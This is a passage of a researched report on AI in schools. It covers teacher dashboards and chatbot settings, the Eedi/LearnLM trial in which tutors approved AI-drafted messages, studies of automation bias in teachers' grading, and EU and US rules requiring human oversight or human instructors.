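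The researchers tried ClassAid in one 75-minute session with 54 graduate students, an instructor and two teaching assistants. Everyone began with hints only. When nobody had finished the first task after ten minutes, the staff let the AI choose how to help. Once half the class had finished, they switched those still struggling to working code, and they returned the class to hints for the second task. They changed the setting for the whole class eight times and, after looking through the records of 46 students, for 22 individually. Five students got help in person.

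ClassAid also alerts staff when the AI has given code to a student three times in a row, when a student has disliked three of its replies during one task, and when a student finishes a task in under three minutes. These rules produced only 15 alerts in the session, and the staff dealt with 12 of them. A separate chart of common errors showed many students making the same mistake because the instructor had forgotten to explain a term, so the instructor explained it to everyone.

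One student kept asking for answers, and the instructor switched that student's AI to silent. The student asked why, which led to a conversation about thinking independently. Software could have applied the same limit automatically, but then the student would have had nobody to ask about it.

On a seven-point scale, students gave an average of 4.9 to the statement that the instructor's changes helped them learn and 5.4 to the statement that they would like to change the setting themselves. A professor who reviewed the system feared that students would keep choosing the setting that gives them code. The survey partly supports this worry, since 43% preferred feedback with code and only 15% preferred hints. The rest liked letting the AI choose.

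The session had no comparison group and did not test what students could do without the AI. It also had one staff member for every 18 adult students, all sitting at computers. A teacher alone with 30 twelve-year-olds would have far less time to read records and adjust settings.

### Setting the limits before the lesson

A teacher can avoid some of this work by writing the AI's instructions in advance. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* reports on 16 teachers in Washington state who tried this in spring 2025 with 39 middle and high school classes in subjects from English to science. Each teacher wrote hidden instructions for a chatbot and an opening message for students. A teacher might tell the chatbot to act as a coach, ask one question at a time and stop once the student had two points backed by evidence. During the lesson, a dashboard showed who had started,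 who had finished and how many messages each student had sent. Students could call the teacher into a chat, and the teacher could get a summary of the chat with one click.

The 878 students had 1,479 conversations. About 71% stayed fully on the teacher's task, 28% stayed partly on it, and fewer than 1% went mostly off it. The researchers also rated the level of thinking in each activity and conversation on a four-level scale, from recalling facts (level 1) to extended work with several sources (level 4). Although most conversations stayed on task, 38% fell short of the level the teacher had aimed for. When teachers aimed for level 3, which calls for reasoning and evidence, 46% fell short.

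Some instructions seemed to help. When the teacher had said exactly what a finished task looked like, conversations came 0.22 levels closer to the intended level, which is more than half of the average shortfall of 0.39. When teachers told the chatbot not to give direct answers, it gave a final answer in 8% of conversations, compared with 16% otherwise. Students could still get answers by asking for them. The chatbot gave one in 26% of the conversations in which students asked outright, and in about 13% of the others. A teacher who tells the chatbot not to give direct answers therefore still needs to look at some of the chats.

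These are associations, because teachers chose their own instructions, and those who defined the finish clearly may also have taught differently. An AI model rated the conversations, and a researcher who checked 50 of them agreed with its most important ratings 87% of the time. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes the tool.

Students chatted with the AI individually, but teachers usually ended the activity by having them compare ideas in groups or as a class. A teacher running a jigsaw lesson could use the same sequence. Each student would have a short chat with the AI to prepare an explanation, then do the group work without it. To give the chat a clear end, the teacher could ask students to write two questions their group might ask them.

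### Who decides who works together

Other tools help a teacher move students between solo and paired work. *Balancing Teacher and Student Agency* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for algebra. After each answer a student gives while practicing alone, the software updates its estimate of what that student has mastered. It suggests pairs based on how much two students' knowledge differs and whether either is struggling, and proposes a task for each pair. One student solves the problem while the other tutors, with hints from the software on what to say. The teacher decides whether and when to pair students, and what they work on.

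According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier field study found that teachers could run lessons this way. The 2026 study examined who should have control. The researchers showed 17 teachers and 13 students storyboards of possible arrangements and had them rank these and explain their choices. The resulting advice is to begin with clear guidance from the teacher and give students more say as the activity goes on.

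Students and teachers often disagree about who should choose partners. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which students wanted more control over whom they worked with, while teachers wanted to decide because friends who pair up may chat about other things. One of those studies tried teacher-led, student-led and software-led pairing in real classrooms.

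Nagashima and colleagues showed 16 school students and 15 teachers in Germany storyboards about who should choose the learning material, when the AI should offer help, what data it should receive, and who should work with whom. Students and teachers disagreed about how far to trust AI, the social and emotional side of learning with it, and data sharing. What they wanted from the AI also depended on how well teachers and students got along in general. The same menu of AI settings may therefore work well in one class but cause arguments in another.

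In a jigsaw, the teacher has good reason to keep the final say over partners, because free choice would undo the mixing of students that the method is designed for. But the pairing software uses only data about algebra, so it could match a student with someone who has been mocking them for weeks because the two have complementary skills. Students know about these conflicts, sometimes before the teacher does, so a teacher could let them object to a partner in private without letting them pick one.

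### Evidence on learning and evidence on use

Of these tools, only the glasses have evidence from a randomized trial that they improve learning. The other studies looked at whether people managed to use a tool or liked the idea of it.

| Tool | What researchers studied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lumilo glasses | 18 randomly assigned classes, 286 students | Gains on a mathematics test |
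| ClassAid | One session with 54 graduate students | Use, opinions and quality of the AI's feedback |
| Teacher-written prompts | 1,479 chats in 39 classes | Whether chats stayed on task and reached the intended level |
| Pairing tool | 17 teachers and 13 students viewing storyboards | Preferences about control |

Even the evidence for the glasses comes from students practicing alone. The tutoring software recorded every step they typed, so the information it passed on was reliable. A display for a group discussion would have to rely on microphones, which often miss or garble what children say. The teacher could correct some of the resulting errors by walking over to listen, but only if false alarms were rare enough that the teacher kept responding to alerts.

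### Workload, blind spots and surveillance

A display gives a busy teacher one more thing to watch. When teachers tried the glasses in replayed lessons, seeing more struggling students also made them more aware of how few they could help, and some found it stressful to choose whom to help. Educators who reviewed ClassAid complained that they had to piece together a student's behavior from several screens. Zhang and colleagues accept that the settings would be harder to manage in larger classes, and suggest that students could request changes or make a limited number themselves.

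Holstein and colleagues chose glasses over a tablet so that teachers could keep their eyes on the class. Teachers also proposed adjustable alerts for busy moments, which the researchers left for future work. The learning gains suggest that, for experienced teachers, the benefits outweighed the extra work.

Displays may also draw teachers' attention to whatever the software can measure. The glasses could show that a student was making errors in algebra, but not that the student was lonely. The designers reply that teachers combine the alerts with what they already know. For example, one alert suggested that a student was abusing hints. The teacher thought this was out of character, went over and discovered that the student was colorblind and could not tell the software's green "correct" from its red "incorrect". In another class, a normally hardworking student had stopped working and was playing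 online games. The teacher asked how the student was feeling, heard about a recent breakup and allowed a day off from mathematics.

In both cases, the software flagged something and the teacher worked out what it meant. That depended on knowing the student, and a substitute teacher might have just told both students to get on with their work. Alerts also help only the students who set them off. In group work, a child whom the others politely ignore might never trigger one, so teachers have reason to visit every table during the lesson, whatever the display shows.

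Surveillance is a harder problem, because it may be part of why the glasses helped. If students tried harder mainly because they felt watched, a school could get some of the benefit by watching them more. Holstein told The Hechinger Report that the study should not be used this way. He expects the effect to fade as the novelty wears off, and does not want students to feel "policed by the teacher".

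Students' reactions were mixed but mostly positive. One was afraid at the start of a lesson that the teacher would "spy on us", but said afterwards that it was awesome how the teacher "just knew when I needed help". About seven of the ten ClassAid students interviewed liked having AI help that their instructor could also see, and one said that asking the instructor directly felt intimidating. The ClassAid students were adults writing code, however, and children might feel differently about a system that records what they say to their friends.

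Teachers could reduce the intrusion by controlling what happens to the information. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, interviewed 15 American educators about AI that helps students explore careers. The educators wanted to decide when a student's activity should count as evidence about the student, whether the system should keep the resulting conclusions, who could see them and what anyone should do about them. They were wary of guidance that treated a young person's developing interests as settled. The study did not test a working system, but the same questions apply to group work. An alert that a student has said nothing for ten minutes is useful while the teacher can still walk over. If the system keeps the alert, next year's teacher may assume the student is quiet before hearing them speak.

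## Checking what the AI says to students

A teacher who writes an AI's instructions before a lesson still doesn't know what it will tell a particular student. The most direct safeguard is for someone to read each message and decide whether to send it. A researcher quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) says its effectiveness "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

### A tutor behind every message

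*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) contains the most detailed record of people approving an AI's messages to schoolchildren. It describes a trial that Google and Eedi ran in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The students used Eedi's mathematics platform for an hour a week in their normal lessons, and the platform offered help whenever a student got the first question on a topic wrong.

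Ninety-one students, chosen at random, got a short hint that Eedi had written in advance for the mistake they had made. The other 74 got a text chat. For each chat, the platform randomly assigned a human tutor either to write the messages alone or to supervise LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers working remotely. When supervising, they could send, edit or replace LearnLM's draft, but they had to keep revising until they were satisfied sending the message as their own.

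LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception that usually leads to that answer. A group agent has no such information, because nobody has listed in advance the mistakes students might make in a discussion.

Students could not see whether the tutor was writing alone or supervising the AI, although the consent process had explained that tutors might use AI. LearnLM was also instructed not to reveal that it was a bot. A school that tells students which messages come from AI might get a different result. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study by Nazaretsky and colleagues in which students found feedback of the same quality less credible once they knew that an AI had written it.

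### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unedited. Half of the 926 edits changed 59 characters or fewer, and some only removed an emoji.

The researchers sorted the edits by their main purpose. About 410 changed the pace of the conversation, usually by letting a student move on after finding the right answer. About 180 changed the tone. Tutors were therefore mostly using their judgment about the student. One tutor described a child who had solved the problem, faced yet another question about it and asked, "Can I go now?" Another wanted to greet a girl she had already helped twice, but LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions.

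About 310 edits made a message clearer or more accurate, but few of them seem to have corrected mathematics. In one, the tutor replaced an abstract question about subtracting 0 from 20 with "So how many students are in the class?" A later review found only five drafts with factual errors and none with harmful content. One draft said that a student had answered "Certain" when the answer was "Impossible", and another gave the word for triangle in Chinese characters. The true number of errors could be higher, because the reviewers checked only drafts that tutors had edited and would not have counted an error that a tutor missed.

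Tutors made some of the edits to compensate for poor instructions to the AI. Eedi had allowed LearnLM to "dig deeper" after a correct answer, in case the student had guessed, and had asked it to use a creative variety of emojis. Tutors then spent time cutting the follow-up short and deleting the emojis. Changing the instructions might have prevented many of these edits.

It is also unclear whether the edits helped students learn more. A student who says "I've got it" may be right, or may have guessed and want to leave. The researchers did not compare outcomes for similar students who received the edited and unedited versions of a message.

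### What students learned

The table shows how often students answered correctly after each kind of help. Under the researchers' statistical model, each range has a 95% chance of containing the true rate.

| Measure | Written hint | Human tutor | AI supervised by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| At least one later question on the topic | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
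| First question on the next topic | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

Both kinds of chat were much better than a hint at helping students correct the mistake they had just made. The last row is a better test of learning because students had to answer a new question without help. Supervised AI was 5.5 percentage points ahead of tutors working alone, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points in the tutors' favor to 12.4 points in the AI's. The researchers estimated a 93.6% chance that supervised AI was better.

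Eedi announced that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human tutoring, which is too confident because the trial's range of plausible results includes no difference. In its newsletter, Eedi more carefully called the trial "a small first study". The trial measured progress on the next topic on the same day, so it also doesn't show what students remembered a month later.

The comparison may understate the AI's advantage. Tutors switched between supervising LearnLM and teaching alone, and three of the five interviewed said they had learned from its questions. If they used those questions when they taught alone, those sessions would have improved.

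### Nobody sent the drafts unchecked

The trial cannot show what the tutors' review added, because a tutor reviewed every message LearnLM wrote. Perhaps the drafts were good enough to send unedited and the tutors' changes made no difference to learning, or perhaps many students would have become frustrated and stopped answering without those changes. The results in the table fit either explanation. The trial would have needed another group of students who received LearnLM's drafts directly to tell which is right.

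A larger trial has the same gap. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) describes a registered design that compares hints, human tutors and two versions of an AI tutor, one of which also receives information about the student's past performance. According to Eedi's *Launched*, 1,525 students at ten schools were to take part over 12 weeks, and a human tutor would review every message in both AI groups. The trial could show whether an AI that knows more about a student teaches better, but without an unsupervised group it could not show whether the AI needs a supervisor. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 and had apparently not published them by early December.

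Trials of written feedback also tend to leave out a group that gets AI feedback without a person selecting it. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports on a course in which 354 undergraduates got feedback from teaching assistants, only some of whom could use AI suggestions. According to the Stanford review of AI in education by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, assistants with the suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback, and better feedback, in the same time. Their students' revisions scored higher, but the students did not do significantly better on a later test. This is good evidence for giving AI suggestions to people who give feedback, but the trial did not test sending the suggestions straight to students.

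Borchers and colleagues describe a study by Khojasteh and colleagues that compared feedback from teachers, from AI and from both on writing in a second language. The combination produced the largest gains in coherence and grammatical accuracy. But adding a teacher's own feedback to an AI's is different from checking what the AI wrote, and students may have benefited just from getting more feedback.

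### An unfair grade from an AI

A school may gain little from having reviewers if they tend to miss errors. To measure automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too much, researchers need an output they know is wrong. They also need to see how people respond to the same error from a person, because people defer to colleagues too.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. They also varied the exercise. In one version the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. In the other, only one answer was right, so the student deserved a 2 and the 5 was too generous. A list beside the exercise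 marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers calculated how far it was from the fair one:

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it would have a gap of 0. When the grade was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 points among teachers who thought the grade came from a colleague and 1.59 among those who thought it came from an AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.50. When the grade was too generous, the label made no clear difference to the gap.

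On average, teachers corrected only about half of the three-point error in the harsh grade, even when they thought a colleague had made it and could see which answers were right. The problem therefore has little to do with AI. The suggested 5 may have pulled their own grades towards it, but every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment cannot show what they would have given without one.

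The teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5), yet they corrected the harsh grade less when it was labeled as AI-generated. Those who thought more highly of the grader's ability also corrected the grade less, and Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness can look like competence. But the researchers asked about ability only after the teachers had graded, so some teachers may have been justifying the grades they had just given.

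This was an online survey about one fictional exercise, with a €0.50 donation to charity for taking part. Teachers might take more care over a real student's grade, but they would have less help, because real work does not come with a list of which answers are right. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers who miss an obvious error will miss subtler ones in AI-written teaching material. That seems likely, but there doesn't appear to be an experiment in which researchers plant errors in lesson plans or hints and count how many of them teachers find.

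### Experience, confidence and warnings

Teaching experience made no clear difference to how much teachers deferred to the AI. The tendency to defer was clear among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, those in the humanities and those confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but a school may be choosing badly if it gives the job of checking AI to its keenest user. The Hechinger Report quotes a similar warning from Victoria Yaneva of the National Board of Medical Examiners, an American testing organization, who said that people enthusiastic about AI miss more of its errors than skeptics do.

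The Greek experiment did not test training, the obvious remedy. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou says that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. The team is developing a program to teach this.

Warning people that the AI can make errors may still help a little. In an experiment with people who were not teachers, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that 93% of participants who were warned later reported noticing errors in the AI's advice, compared with 82% of those who were not. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, and noticing that it makes errors is easier than catching each one.

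It may be more useful to have teachers decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. Walker and colleagues describe a small trial by Islam and colleagues with 42 American undergraduates. Students who had to answer a question themselves before consulting an AI rated it as less credible than students who could use it freely did. A teacher could do the same by grading a few essays before opening the AI's grades. This takes longer, but if the grades differ, the teacher has a reason to look again.

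### Few edits can mean two things

Outside experiments, nobody knows in advance which AI outputs are wrong, so researchers often measure how much teachers change them. Borchers and colleagues did this with 1,349 pieces of AI-drafted feedback on short written answers. The feedback was drafted for 117 teachers, many of them in Brazil. The teachers first marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the AI then drafted a comment that they could edit. They sent 78% of the drafts unchanged. About half of the teachers never edited a draft, while a tenth changed roughly two-thirds or more of the drafts they received.

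Teachers who never edited may have been careless, or may have seen only a handful of good drafts. They had also already decided whether the student was right, which was the most important judgment. When teachers did edit, they cut the average comment from 48 words to 41 and often replaced an explanation with a plain correction. These edits did not necessarily improve the comments. Students may be more willing to read a short comment, but they may also lose the explanation that would have helped them understand.

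Researchers have drawn different conclusions from seeing people make few changes to AI-written teaching materials. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) describes a system that writes lesson plans in Kannada and English for Indian schools with few resources. Reviewers changed little in the plans overall, which the paper takes as a sign that the content was reliable, although some complained that the stated learning goals were superficial and needed extensive work. In Turkey, Sungu and colleagues gave secondary school teachers an AI assistant, and the teachers mostly used it to make materials that they accepted with minimal revision. The researchers took this as a sign that teachers had handed over part of their job.

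Walker and colleagues also report that students in the Turkish trial whose teachers had the assistant became less motivated and somewhat less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Test scores did not change overall, but they fell among students of the weaker teachers. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* explains that the researchers identified these teachers by their performance before the experiment. The trial shows that a school can't judge an AI assistant by whether teachers are happy to use its output. It does not prove that poor checking caused the harm, since the assistant may have affected lessons in other ways.

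Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to online tutors, helped weaker tutors most. The difference may be how much a person needs to know to use the output. A tutor can judge a one-sentence question fairly quickly, while someone reviewing a whole worksheet has to know the topic, the class and what should come next.

### What a reviewer needs

People who check what an AI tells students need to know the subject. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), one teacher recalled that only three or four of the twelve questions in an AI-generated test matched the textbook. The teacher kept using AI for tests but checked every question against the book. Another said they had to abandon attempts to teach a topic with AI, and afterwards always read the textbook before using AI. A third warned that AI can present wrong content in a polished structure, and that a teacher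 who doesn't know the subject would pass the errors on. This is a serious problem for schools that employ guides, who may know no more about the topic than the students. Certified teachers may also lack that knowledge, as the teachers' own test results in Morazán showed.

Knowing the student matters just as much, judging by what the LearnLM tutors changed. The Greek teachers made a similar point when invited to comment, mentioning students who had missed lessons through illness, had learning difficulties or lived in abusive homes. An AI would not learn any of this from the exercise. A class teacher usually knows more about it than a remote tutor does.

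Checking AI output takes time that schools often fail to count. *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (Mishra, 2025) summarizes interviews by Selwyn and two colleagues with 57 secondary school teachers in Sweden and Australia. All had experience with AI and felt confident using it, yet they spent much of their time checking, adjusting and rejecting what it produced. None of the experiments on teachers varied how much time they had, so there is no good estimate of how quickly checking gets worse under time pressure. If a school introduces AI to save time and then leaves no time for review, teachers will probably approve its output without reading much of it.

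The reviewer also needs to be able to overrule the AI without justifying every change. The human tutors who reviewed LearnLM's messages could rewrite anything, and they had a clear standard because each message went out as if they had written it. A teacher who must fill in a form to reject an AI's grade has much less incentive to do so.

Finally, somebody should keep the AI's drafts next to the versions that students received. The LearnLM record showed that pace was the main problem, which the company could then address in its instructions. A record can also reveal problems that no single message shows. If an AI writes warmer comments to boys than to girls, each comment may look fine alone. Few researchers look for such patterns. The Hechinger Report heard of a review of about 250 studies of AI-written test questions and scoring, in which only one study had checked for bias against particular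 groups of students.

A school could use the same record to test its reviewers. It could occasionally add a draft with a known error, after telling staff that it will do so, and remove any that reviewers miss before students see it. The share of these errors that reviewers catch would be a far better measure of their checking than the share of drafts they edit.

### When checking everything wastes time

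There is a good argument against having someone approve every message, which is that it loses most of what an AI tutor could save. If LearnLM made only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, tutors had to read more than 700 messages for each error they caught. Supervising the AI also didn't make them much more productive. In a small simulation after the trial, with tutors playing the students, those supervising the AI could handle 3.5 conversations at once instead of 2.3, but each conversation took longer. They completed about 41 an hour, compared with 35 when they wrote everything themselves.

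Some AI feedback also works well without a teacher. Walker and colleagues cite a trial by Meyer and colleagues in German secondary schools, where students who got AI feedback on their writing did about as well, both in revising it and on later writing, as students who got a teacher's feedback. Accepting an AI's answer can be sensible. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they required, with help from an AI that was right 95% of the time. The teachers tended to follow its suggestions and became more accurate. Many of the AI's errors were on questions that called for analysis, so a reviewer who knew this could have concentrated on those.

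However, the figure of 700 messages counts only factual errors. If the changes of pace and tone were worthwhile, a tutor improved about one draft in six. LearnLM may also be less accurate in other lessons. Mathematics questions with known answers and misconceptions are easy to check, and the researchers say the trial is weak evidence about subjects such as history or literature. In a group discussion the AI has to follow several speakers, and the expert who moderated the Jigsaw Interactive Agent held back more than half of its messages.

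Leaving students to check the AI themselves would be risky. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) reports on a course that replaced lectures with AI-supported study and weekly tests. Of 18 students surveyed, seven said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI's explanation was wrong.

That course used a compromise for marking, in which the AI flagged the answers it was uncertain how to mark and a person reviewed them. This saves a lot of time if the flagged answers are the ones the AI gets wrong, but it doesn't catch mistakes in answers the AI marks with high confidence. Borchers and colleagues tried to predict from the text alone which drafts a teacher would edit. Given one edited and one unedited draft, their best program could pick out the edited one about 75% of the time, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 54%, barely better than guessing. Because some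 teachers edit almost nothing, a program trained on their edits would also learn to ignore the problems they overlooked.

A school could begin by reviewing every message the AI sends to students and then, if it makes few errors, check only flagged messages and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is important because it can reveal errors the AI states confidently, which flagging may miss. Full review should continue longer for grades and other decisions that affect a student for years than for hints about a single exercise.

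In an activity-based lesson, the material students receive at the start may deserve more checking than anything the AI says later. The teacher can read it before class. Mistakes in it can also do more damage, because a student whose jigsaw card contains a mistake passes it on in their own words to the other five in the group, who have no text to check it against.

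## Laws and rules that require a human in charge

A law that puts a human in charge of classroom AI may require an adult to be in the room, to be a qualified teacher, to review what the AI produces, or only to take responsibility for the results. An adult can be in the room all day without being a qualified teacher, and a qualified teacher can be legally responsible for a course while software does nearly all the teaching. A school therefore has to check exactly what the rule that applies to it requires.

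### Explaining fractions and grading them in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its strictest conditions for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Act's current text, which lists four such uses in education: deciding admissions or assigning students to institutions, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education a student should receive, and watching for prohibited behavior during tests.

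The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify an evaluation as high-risk only if it contributes to a grade, a qualification or another decision that affects a student's educational path, so feedback that just helps the student improve is not high-risk.

Suppose a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5, and a chatbot explains why the denominators have to match and then offers an easier exercise. Under the draft guidelines, this chatbot is not high-risk. It becomes high-risk if it also writes an end-of-unit report that the teacher uses to decide the student's grade. A program that uses the student's answers to recommend a lower-level mathematics course is also high-risk.

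The same reasoning should apply to group work. An agent that asks a quiet student for an opinion would presumably not be high-risk. The guidelines also exclude dashboards that track engagement for teachers from the high-risk category. An agent that scores each student's contributions for a participation grade would be high-risk.

Some cases are harder to classify. The Act's wording covers evaluations used "to steer the learning process", which could describe any software that, like Alpha's, keeps students from moving on until they answer 90% of the questions correctly. The draft guidelines exclude programs that adjust difficulty but include programs that determine which course or training module a student takes next. The final version may change this distinction, and courts do not have to follow the Commission's interpretation.

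The high-risk rules apply to a grading system even if a teacher approves every grade, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The Act exempts some minor tasks, such as averaging grades a teacher has already given or checking a teacher's exam for ambiguous wording. But the exemption never applies if the system profiles students, which roughly means analyzing their personal data to evaluate or predict something about them.

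### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They are also expected to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, the school, as the organization using the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

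These articles don't require the overseer to be a teacher, to sit in the classroom or to approve each output. But competence should include knowing the subject, because someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one can hardly interpret an automatic mathematics grade. People who have the power to overrule a grade also may not use it well. The Greek teachers who could change an unfair grade corrected only about half of the error.

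Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI. It would therefore not stop a school from letting students use the fractions chatbot without a teacher present, although national education law and the school's duty of care might.

The ban on inferring students' emotions applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but a system that falls under one of them may still count as high-risk. The ban allows a dashboard to show the teacher that a student has said nothing for ten minutes, but not to infer from the student's face or voice that they are bored. A school would have trouble justifying that inference on safety grounds.

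That ban has applied since February 2025, but schools have longer to prepare for the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules for education until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities, which probably include many state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A school that buys a grading system now may therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applies.

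The same regulation weakened the duty of schools and companies to ensure that people working with AI know enough about it. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, a requirement that is easier to meet with a single training session.

### American laws that require a human instructor

The clearest American rules apply to community colleges. The California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928* (2026) summarizes two state laws. The 2024 law requires the instructor of record for each community college course to be a person who meets the minimum qualifications for the job. The 2025 law requires instructors, librarians, counselors and several other kinds of staff to be qualified people too.

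An earlier, stricter version of the California Legislature's *AB2370* (2024) would have barred colleges from using AI to replace faculty in teaching and in regular interaction with students. The version that replaced it specifies who the instructor must be, but not how much the instructor must teach. A college could perhaps comply by naming a qualified person and leaving most of the teaching to software.

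The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201*, in effect since January 2026, requires a qualified faculty member to teach each community college course. It forbids colleges from replacing that person with AI as the only source of instruction, but lets faculty use AI in their teaching. A course could therefore still rely heavily on AI.

In June 2026, California passed a law that defines public school employees and contractors as "natural persons", or human beings. GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026) reproduces the text. Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027. That headline overstates the law, which doesn't limit what software may teach and so would not in itself prevent a school from hiring guides and buying its lessons from a company.

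The California Senate Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as primarily a statement of intent. The bill's original version would also have barred schools from requiring educators to use educational technology. Legislators dropped that provision after concerns that such limits would disrupt attendance systems, grading platforms and support for students with disabilities.

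### Oklahoma's review requirement

Oklahoma's law on AI in schools goes further than the others. According to BillSponsor's *Oklahoma Senate Bill 1734* (2026), the governor approved it on 12 May 2026. Under the Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026), a teacher or other school employee must supervise any classroom use of AI, and school employees remain responsible for decisions. AI may not be the primary basis for grades, discipline, placement or promotion.

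The law also requires an educator or authorized employee to review the AI's output before anyone uses it in instruction or feedback. Read literally, this means someone must approve each chatbot reply before a student sees it, which a teacher with 25 students chatting at once could not do. But the law defines student-facing tools as those that give students content, feedback or assistance, which suggests that legislators expected students to use them fairly directly.

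The state education department must issue guidance, and each district must adopt its own policy before the 2027–28 school year. The guidance or the policies could clarify whether it is enough to approve a chatbot's instructions and check a sample of its replies. Until then, a cautious school could limit AI to material that a teacher can read in advance, such as jigsaw cards.

The reviewer doesn't have to be a licensed teacher, so a guide could legally approve an explanation without knowing whether it was right. Parents may withdraw a child from student-facing AI at any time, and the school must not penalize the child or withhold core lessons. A school that uses a group agent would therefore need a version of the activity that works equally well without the agent.

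More laws may follow. By June 2026, FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed 71 bills in 27 states on AI in classroom instruction, 11 of which had become law. One South Carolina bill would forbid AI from replacing licensed teachers in core instruction or grading. This would be a much clearer obstacle to schools run by guides than California's law. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the education law* (2026), introduced in July, also concerns human-led instruction.

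Federal policy mostly encourages schools to use AI. FutureEd notes that President Trump issued an executive order promoting AI literacy and classroom use, and that the Department of Education made AI a priority for grants. The department's July 2025 letter about spending federal money on AI lists leadership by educators among its principles for responsible use. The letter is guidance and doesn't set a national requirement for a teacher to be present.

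### States that refused schools without teachers

States can also decide whether a school without academic teachers gets public money. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, need official approval to open. By March 2026, Alpha had applied to open them in at least ten states, and only Arizona had approved, according to an investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica. The reporters verified applications in Texas, Arizona, Arkansas, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Utah.

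Officials in all six states worried about how teachers' role would change if software gave the lessons. One in Utah feared the adults would act more like "a life coach". Many officials also doubted that two hours a day was enough, or that the software covered their state's curriculum. In Utah, Alpha's representatives admitted they had not checked the state's standards before applying.

Some of the objections would have applied to any charter school. Officials questioned the enrollment forecasts and the lack of local support. At least two state boards objected to MacKenzie Price and her husband sitting on the school's oversight board while the school paid their companies. Another common concern was that Alpha had tried its model only with children from affluent families or on scholarships. An applicant with independent results and a separate board might have done better, so the refusals don't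 show that these states would reject every school without teachers.

Even in Texas, the board of education voted against approval in summer 2025, although the state's education commissioner had recommended it. Alpha then gained access to public money through the state's new voucher program, which helps families pay for private schools. The program requires only that a school operate in Texas, be accredited, have been open for at least two years and give annual standardized tests. It has accepted most of Alpha's more than 30 Texas campuses, regardless of who or what teaches the lessons.

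### New York City and Los Angeles limit students' use

In September 2026, the country's two largest school districts restricted what students may do with AI, whether or not a teacher is present. For the 2026–27 school year, New York City has barred software with student-facing generative AI at every level from its program for two-year-olds through eighth grade. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the ban affects nearly 600,000 students. Exceptions include assistive technology for students with disabilities and tools for English learners.

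New York City high schools can apply to join one of five AI pilots, which will involve at most 50,000 students and five classes per school. The city requires "direct supervision of a trained educator". But New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* explains that the tools let a teacher concentrate on one small group while the software helps other students. That teacher is in the room but isn't reading what the AI tells everyone else, so "direct supervision" seems to mean being present more than reviewing the AI's output.

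The pilots limit how long students use the tools, for example to 15 minutes a week for reading practice and 20 minutes for mathematics. Intel's program is the closest to an activity-based lesson. Its students identify problems in their community and develop AI solutions over a semester, using the tool for one period a week.

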